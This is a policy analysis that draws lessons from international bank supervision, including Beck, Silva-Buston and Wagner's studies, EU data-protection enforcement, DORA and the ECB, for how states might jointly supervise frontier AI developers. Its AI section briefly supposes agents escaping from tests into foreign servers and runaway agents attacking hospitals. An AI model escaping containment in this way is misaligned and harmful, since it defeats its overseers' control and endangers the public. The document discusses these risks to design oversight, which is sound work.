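Colleges, shared reviews and crisis groups work only if states choose to cooperate. Economic research suggests that cooperation between bank supervisors makes banks safer, though not the largest ones, and that banks respond by moving some of their risk to countries outside the agreements. The European Union has tried stronger arrangements, which take some decisions away from national authorities. AI developers create cross-border dangers that could justify such an arrangement, but the states that would have to agree to it differ far more than EU members do.

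### Do cooperation agreements make banks safer?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2023 finance journal article by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*. They searched supervisors' websites and official documents for agreements among 93 countries between 1995 and 2013. By 2013, only 522 of the 4,278 country pairs, about 12 per cent, had an agreement.

They then studied 197 banks with foreign subsidiaries. For each bank and year, they calculated the share of the subsidiaries' assets in countries whose supervisor had an agreement with the home supervisor. They tested whether a bank became safer than its own average as this share rose, after allowing for worldwide trends and changes in the bank and its home economy.

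Their main measure of safety is the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from losing all its capital:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1 per cent on its assets, has equity worth 9 per cent of them, and has a return that usually varies by 0.5 percentage points. Its Z-score is 20, so its return would have to fall by 20 times the usual variation to wipe out its equity. If the variation fell to 0.4 points, the score would rise to 25.

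More cooperation was associated with an improvement of about that size. When the covered share rose by one standard deviation, or 44.5 percentage points, the Z-score rose by 24 per cent. It rose by 53 per cent for the smaller half of the banks and did not change significantly for the larger half. "Smaller" is relative here, since every bank in the sample owned at least one bank abroad. Cooperation also worked only for banks with few subsidiaries, so the obstacle may be complexity rather than size.

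Among the smaller banks, cooperation was associated with steadier profits but not with more capital. This makes sense because a home supervisor can read a capital ratio in a report but needs a colleague in the host country to judge the loans made there. The benefit was greater where supervisors were strict, especially in the home country, and where the law required a certified outside auditor. Cooperation seems to add to good national supervision rather than replace it.

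Beck and colleagues accept that they have not conclusively shown cause and effect. For example, countries may sign agreements because their banks are in trouble, which would hide part of the benefit. As a check, the researchers predicted which countries would cooperate from how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly. The result for smaller banks held, but with only borderline statistical significance. Countries that vote alike may also have other ties that make their banks more stable, so the check supports a causal link but does not prove it.

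### Where the risk goes

A bank can respond to closer supervision by moving its risks elsewhere. In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) examined 268 supervisory cooperation agreements and found that when agreements covered a banking group's operations in some countries, the group moved lending and risk to its subsidiaries in others. This distorted a country's foreign lending by 21 per cent on average, and the effect was larger where supervision was weak.

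*Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, explains how the effect was isolated. In 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland had subsidiaries in nine countries, and Britain had a cooperation agreement with only one of them, Mexico. In 2009 Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. For the bank's subsidiary in Argentina, the share of the group's other foreign assets covered by agreements rose from 0.1 to 93 per cent, although nothing had changed between Britain and Argentina.

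The strictest test of whether subsidiaries lent more after their groups came under more agreements compared similar subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also shared a home country. Only the rest of their groups' foreign networks differed. The subsidiaries faced the same local economy and the same two supervisors, so those factors could not explain a difference in lending. The subsidiary whose group had come under more agreements lent more and relied more on borrowed money.

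The shift in risk was smaller if the host had its own agreement with the home supervisor or with the group's other hosts. This shifting may also explain why cooperation had no measurable effect on the largest groups, which have the most places to move risk to.

Some countries may gain when stricter supervision elsewhere pushes lending to them. Beck (2025), in an overview of this research, reports a later finding that the extra loans went mainly to sound companies, which then invested more. A country short of credit may welcome this lending.

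### What the studies can say about colleges

Neither study tests supervisory colleges separately from other types of agreement. In the 2023 study, Beck and colleagues knew the type of agreement for 441 pairs of countries. Of these, 220 had a college, 142 had only a memorandum on information and inspections, 51 had a memorandum on crises, and 28 had a common supervisor. The estimate for bank safety combines all four types. The later study also combines types because, as Beck and colleagues explain in the draft, they could not classify the agreements reliably.

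The data also record cooperation by pair of countries, although each college covers only one bank. A college for a single French bank with a subsidiary in Poland would count as cooperation for every French bank there. It would count the same whether its members met once and exchanged public reports or worked together every week. The 2023 study's data end before the Basel Committee revised its principles for colleges in 2014.

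The studies give reasonable support to cooperation in general, but only indirect support to colleges. The finding about shifted risk is more useful to someone designing a college, because it shows the downside of leaving countries out. Beck and colleagues also found weak statistical evidence that each extra agreement helps more as a bank's coverage becomes complete.

### The financial trilemma

If voluntary cooperation leaves gaps, states may have to give something up to close them. *The Financial Trilemma* (Schoenmaker, 2011) argued that a country can have any two of a stable financial system, banks that operate freely across borders, and national control of financial policy, but not all three.

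The argument is about who pays to rescue a failing bank. Suppose a rescue costs 60 and saves the affected countries a total of 100, so it is worth doing. If the countries start negotiating only when the bank fails, the home country may have to pay alone, and it will do so only if its own benefit is more than 60. Schoenmaker reports that, among the 60 largest banks, American ones did 78 per cent of their business at home in 2005, Asian and Pacific ones 86 per cent, and European ones 53 per cent. If the benefits of a rescue followed the same pattern, the United States would gain 78 and rescue its bank, while a European country would gain only 53 and let its bank fail.

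European countries had two options. They could make foreign banks set up self-sufficient local subsidiaries and accept less integration, or they could move supervision and rescues to the European level.

Mathis (2023), in *Corrigendum to "The financial trilemma"*, showed that the conclusion is too strong. The same model always has another outcome, in which the countries together pay enough to save the bank. In the example, the home country could pay 35 and the others 25, and all of them would be better off than if the bank failed. The three goals are therefore compatible in principle, but countries can still let the bank fail if each doubts that the others will pay. In 2008, the governments that rescued Dexia agreed on how to share the cost, while those responsible for Fortis split that bank up.

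### When a common supervisor is worth having

Beck and Wagner (2016), in *Supranational Supervision*, ask when countries should hand supervision to a common authority. In their model, a supervisor can close a weak bank now or let it carry on and hope that it recovers. If the bank fails later, some of the damage falls abroad. A national supervisor ignores the damage abroad and so waits too long. A common supervisor counts all the damage, but it has to apply the same rule everywhere, because closing a bank in one country while sparing an equally weak one in another would be hard to defend.

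An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Closing the bank recovers 1. Keeping it open returns 1.5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a failure also causes damage, half of it abroad. The table gives the chance of success below which each kind of supervisor would close the bank.

| Damage if a bank fails | Best for everyone | National supervisors | Common supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
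| Similar countries: 1 in each case | 80% for both | 75% for both | 80% for both |
| Different countries: 0 for A's bank, 2 for B's | 67% for A, 86% for B | 67% for A, 80% for B | 80% for both |

When the countries are similar, the common supervisor corrects a mistake that both national supervisors make. When the countries differ, it closes banks in country A that should stay open and does no better in country B than the national supervisor. Common supervision generally becomes more attractive as spillovers grow and less attractive as differences between countries increase.

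The arrangement may leave one country worse off even if it benefits the countries as a group. A financial centre has an especially weak incentive to join, since most of the damage from its own banks' failures falls on other countries and failures abroad may do it little harm.

Beck and Wagner also consider a compromise in which countries agree on a minimum standard that each may exceed. If the countries set the minimum at the right level, this arrangement does at least as well as either national or common supervision. In the example, a minimum of 80 per cent would suit the similar countries, and one of 67 per cent would avoid the common supervisor's mistake in A.

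Countries have behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the 2023 study, Beck and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in spillovers raised the chance of an agreement by 9 percentage points, while the same increase in differences lowered it by 6. These effects are large, since only 12 per cent of country pairs have an agreement.

### One lead authority: Ireland and the one-stop shop

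Joint capital decisions in bank colleges are the EU's mildest step beyond voluntary cooperation. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, goes further. Under its "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU office. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish authority investigates and sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and it does not accept the objections, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute, and the Irish authority has to carry out the ruling.

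The board's decisions have led to much larger fines. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but after the board's ruling in 2021 it fined the company €225 million. In 2023 Ireland planned no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but the board required one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

Speed has been a bigger problem. An Austrian campaign group complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect, and Ireland announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Critics suspect Ireland of leniency towards companies that bring it jobs and a large share of its tax revenue. In its defence, Ireland's regulator was a fairly small office applying an untested law to some of the world's richest companies. A 2025 regulation will generally give lead authorities 15 months to reach a draft decision,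 but only from 2027.

Other authorities can act alone in urgent cases, for up to three months and only on their own territory. Norway did so in July 2023 to stop Meta's behavioural advertising, and that October the board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Any national authority in the EU could act because OpenAI had no main office in the EU at the time. OpenAI has since made an Irish company responsible for its European users, and Ireland's authority now leads its supervision.

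### Joint oversight: technology suppliers to finance

Much of Europe's financial system runs on the computers of a few technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU financial authorities jointly oversee the suppliers that would be hardest to replace. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One authority leads the oversight of each supplier, and national supervisors contribute staff to the team that examines it.

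The lead authority can demand documents and carry out inspections. If a supplier refuses, the authority can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. But the authority's findings are only recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them. If it ignores a serious risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier. The authority can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object.

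DORA has two features that would suit AI. First, officials select companies by how much customers depend on them rather than by where they are headquartered, and the rules cover the cloud companies through which many hospitals and banks buy AI models. Second, any foreign supplier they select must have an EU subsidiary, which gives officials someone to question, although a subsidiary would not contain the risks of a model.

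The regime is too new to have much of a record. Its last resort looks weak, because an order to leave Amazon's cloud could hurt a bank more than the fault that prompted it.

### A common supervisor: the euro area

In June 2012, during a debt crisis, euro-area leaders agreed to create a common bank supervisor. The Single Supervisory Mechanism began work in November 2014. Under it, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises roughly 110 of the largest banks, with teams that combine its own staff and national supervisors. For the Italian bank UniCredit and its German subsidiary, one team has replaced the division between home and host supervisors.

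Three studies summarised by Beck suggest that large banks became more cautious. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes found that banks expecting to come under ECB supervision cut lending and raised their capital ratios compared with banks below the size threshold. Eber and Minoiu found that the supervised banks shrank and relied less on wholesale debt, which can disappear quickly in a crisis. Altavilla and colleagues used data on individual loans and found that the banks lent less to very risky firms and more to firms that were paying on time. This last result is the most encouraging, because it suggests that the banks chose safer borrowers rather than lending less to everyone.

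A common authority can act quickly. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared that the Spanish bank Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. By the next morning the euro area's separate resolution authority had arranged its sale to Santander for one euro. But later that month Italy wound up two banks from the Veneto region under its own law and with public money. Euro-area countries share a supervisor but still have no common deposit insurance, so a failed bank's home country can bear much of the cost.

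A common supervisor also does little for countries outside its area. Beck gives the example of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where UniCredit had 24 per cent of the market in 2017, while the local subsidiary made up 0.4 per cent of UniCredit's balance sheet. Cooperation matters far more to Bosnia than to the bank's home supervisor.

| Arrangement | Speed | Who answers for decisions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
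| Voluntary college | Depends on the slowest member whose action is necessary | Each authority, for its own decisions | Better information, less success in acting together |
| Lead authority | Often years; urgent local orders within weeks | The lead authority, though a board can overrule it | Very large fines, often after pressure from other authorities |
| Joint oversight | 60 days for a reply, then national action | EU authorities for the findings, national ones for any ban | Too new to judge |
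| Common supervisor | Over two years to create; can act overnight | The ECB, before the European Parliament and the EU courts | Less risk-taking, but part of the cost of failure stays national |

### What this implies for AI developers

The theory gives reasons both for and against a stronger arrangement for AI. Spillovers are large, because stolen weights can be used anywhere and an agent that escapes from a test in California can enter a server in Canberra. If a home state expects to suffer 20 of a possible 100 units of damage, it has no selfish reason to spend 30 on prevention, although the world would gain a net 70.

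But the states concerned disagree about privacy, political speech and how much risk is acceptable, and only a few have a developer of their own. A single supervisor with one rule on political speech would repeat the mistake from country A on a much larger scale. Governments agree more on other matters, since none wants a chatbot to help an amateur make a pathogen or a runaway agent to break into its hospitals. This favours agreed minimum standards for containing agents, protecting weights, testing dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. Each state could decide the rest for itself.

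Joint oversight is easier because there are few frontier developers. One joint team could examine all of them, while 20 host states would have trouble staffing 20 teams. A developer also makes its riskiest decisions in one or two places. In that respect it is more like the smaller banks, for which cooperation worked, than like a banking group with subsidiaries in dozens of countries.

Like the banks, a developer could still move its activities outside the agreement, for example by renting a data centre in another country to train its next model. Its need for chips, electricity and skilled staff would limit where it could go. Beck and colleagues suggest that countries planning an agreement should consult supervisors in the other countries where their banks operate. AI supervisors could similarly consult their counterparts in the countries where developers are most likely to move. The home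 supervisor should also have authority over the company's training in every country.

Each of the stronger arrangements could be applied to AI developers. The AI Office is already a common supervisor for models in 27 host countries. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia could share their work as host states, as EU authorities do under DORA, with one of them leading on each developer.

Making the home state the lead authority for everyone would be riskier. The United States has at least as much reason as Ireland to protect its companies, and host states would have no board to overrule it. Host states should accept such a system only if it came with a vote that could override the lead authority, deadlines for that authority's decisions, and a right to act within their own borders in an emergency.

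A single supervisor for American and Chinese developers is not feasible for now, because neither government would let the other's officials study its best models. Rivals can sometimes agree on something narrower. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement under which Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. Inspectors can count missiles, but Mehta notes that AI capability is not a quantity on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounting identity to check. Sharing warnings about escaped agents and stolen weights would be an easier start, because neither side would have to open its laboratories.

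### Whether market access gives hosts enough leverage

Host states cannot order the United States to join a college. They can only make access to their own markets depend on it.

Host pressure on home supervisors has worked well when the host was the stronger party. Since 1992 the US aviation regulator has assessed whether foreign governments oversee their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in 2023. The US law passed after the BCCI scandal puts similar pressure on the home supervisors of foreign banks.

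Pressure on the United States itself has produced less. In two cases, the US government did about as much as it needed to keep the EU market open. The EU's demand for group-wide supervision of investment banks led only to the SEC's voluntary programme, which covered Lehman Brothers. After the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, President Biden responded in 2022 with new limits on surveillance and a new court to hear Europeans' complaints. Those measures rest on an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

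A threat to close the market may fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States and its developers would lose 10 from proper home supervision and 30 from losing the European market. They would give in if they thought the chance of losing the market was more than one in three. But a ban would spare Europeans harm worth only 15, while losing them the use of the best models, which is worth 25 to them. Europe would be unlikely to carry out the threat, and American officials could work that out. If a good substitute reduced Europe's loss to 10, the threat would become believable.

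Good substitutes for the leading American models are scarce. Kimi K3 trailed them in cyber skills, and a host that switched to it would have to ask who supervises Moonshot, its Chinese developer. Threats of smaller restrictions are more credible than the threat of a total ban. A host could keep a new model out of public contracts, or delay its use in hospitals, until it had seen the home state's test results.

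Hosts would have more influence if they made the same demands together. If the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea all asked for the same incident notices and test records, American developers would have a reason to lobby their own government for one arrangement instead of four. That might bring the United States into a college with modest duties. The United States would almost certainly still refuse a common supervisor, because its position is much like that of Beck and Wagner's financial centre.

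### Proposals for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. The closest to bank supervision is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper's models for it are the international bodies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and money laundering, rather than the Basel Committee.

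They acknowledge that it would be difficult to persuade states to take part, and suggest that shared access to advanced AI might encourage states to join. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models probably made guaranteed access more attractive to American allies, but it also gave them a reason to doubt an American guarantee.

Mehta's 2026 proposal copies the Basel Committee more directly. States would agree on baseline standards and a common format for reports, and authorities such as the AI Office and the British AI Security Institute would apply them at home. Mutual recognition would reward participation, and a public dashboard would track each country's progress. Export controls would put pressure on states that tried to benefit without joining. Mehta does not expect every country to agree, but argues that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction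 would do much to prevent developers from exploiting differences between them.

The division between common standards and national supervisors fits the evidence from banking. Export controls are a less convincing way to enforce it. The United States has by far the strongest controls, so they could push a small country to join but could not keep the United States from leaving. Mehta also concedes that AI has no equivalent to a central bank's emergency lending if the safeguards fail. In banking, that lending gives supervisors time to correct their mistakes.

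Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the Basel Committee and admit that the comparison with bank supervision fails at borders, but they do not propose a Basel-style body. They want developers to start by publishing who can stop a dangerous decision, with contracts to follow and laws later. Under the contracts, the power to stop training or a release would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that no company slowed down alone. States could use the same condition. For instance, a minimum standard might come into force only when Mehta's three jurisdictions had adopted it, so that none of them had to act alone.

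Talk within the G7 of "trusted partners" points to a smaller club. Its members have fairly similar political systems and already share intelligence to varying degrees, so the theory suggests that they could agree on more. The Basel Committee also started small, with the Group of Ten countries, and added China, India and Brazil only in 2009. But a trusted partner still needs a specific right, such as notice before the home state withdraws a model. Britain was as trusted a partner as any in June 2026, and the US government still refused its request for an exemption.

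### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The most prominent current plan includes both rivals. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20's members include the United States, China and the EU, as well as large host states such as India and Brazil. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

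- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

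The points on incidents and independent checks are the most promising, because supervisors could turn them into duties with deadlines. The other two are easier to agree to, but compliance with them is harder to test. None of the four specifies which state must ensure that a particular developer complies, so the Compact could leave the same gap that BCCI used.

Britain has started on some of the practical work. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help host states that cannot test models themselves. But the institute depends on developers and the US government for access to models, and in September it nearly lost access to new American ones.

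A G20 statement could be useful even though it would not be binding. In November 2008, two months after Lehman failed, G20 leaders called for supervisory colleges for all major cross-border financial institutions. In April 2009, in London, they noted that 28 colleges existed and set a June deadline for the rest. Supervisors could act on that instruction because the leaders had specified which firms it covered, what to set up and by when.

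Members of the Manchester Compact could name the AI developers it covers, ask each home state to identify one responsible authority, and set a date for each supervisory college's first meeting. If the United States or China declined, the other members could still agree on a common incident notice and send it to both.
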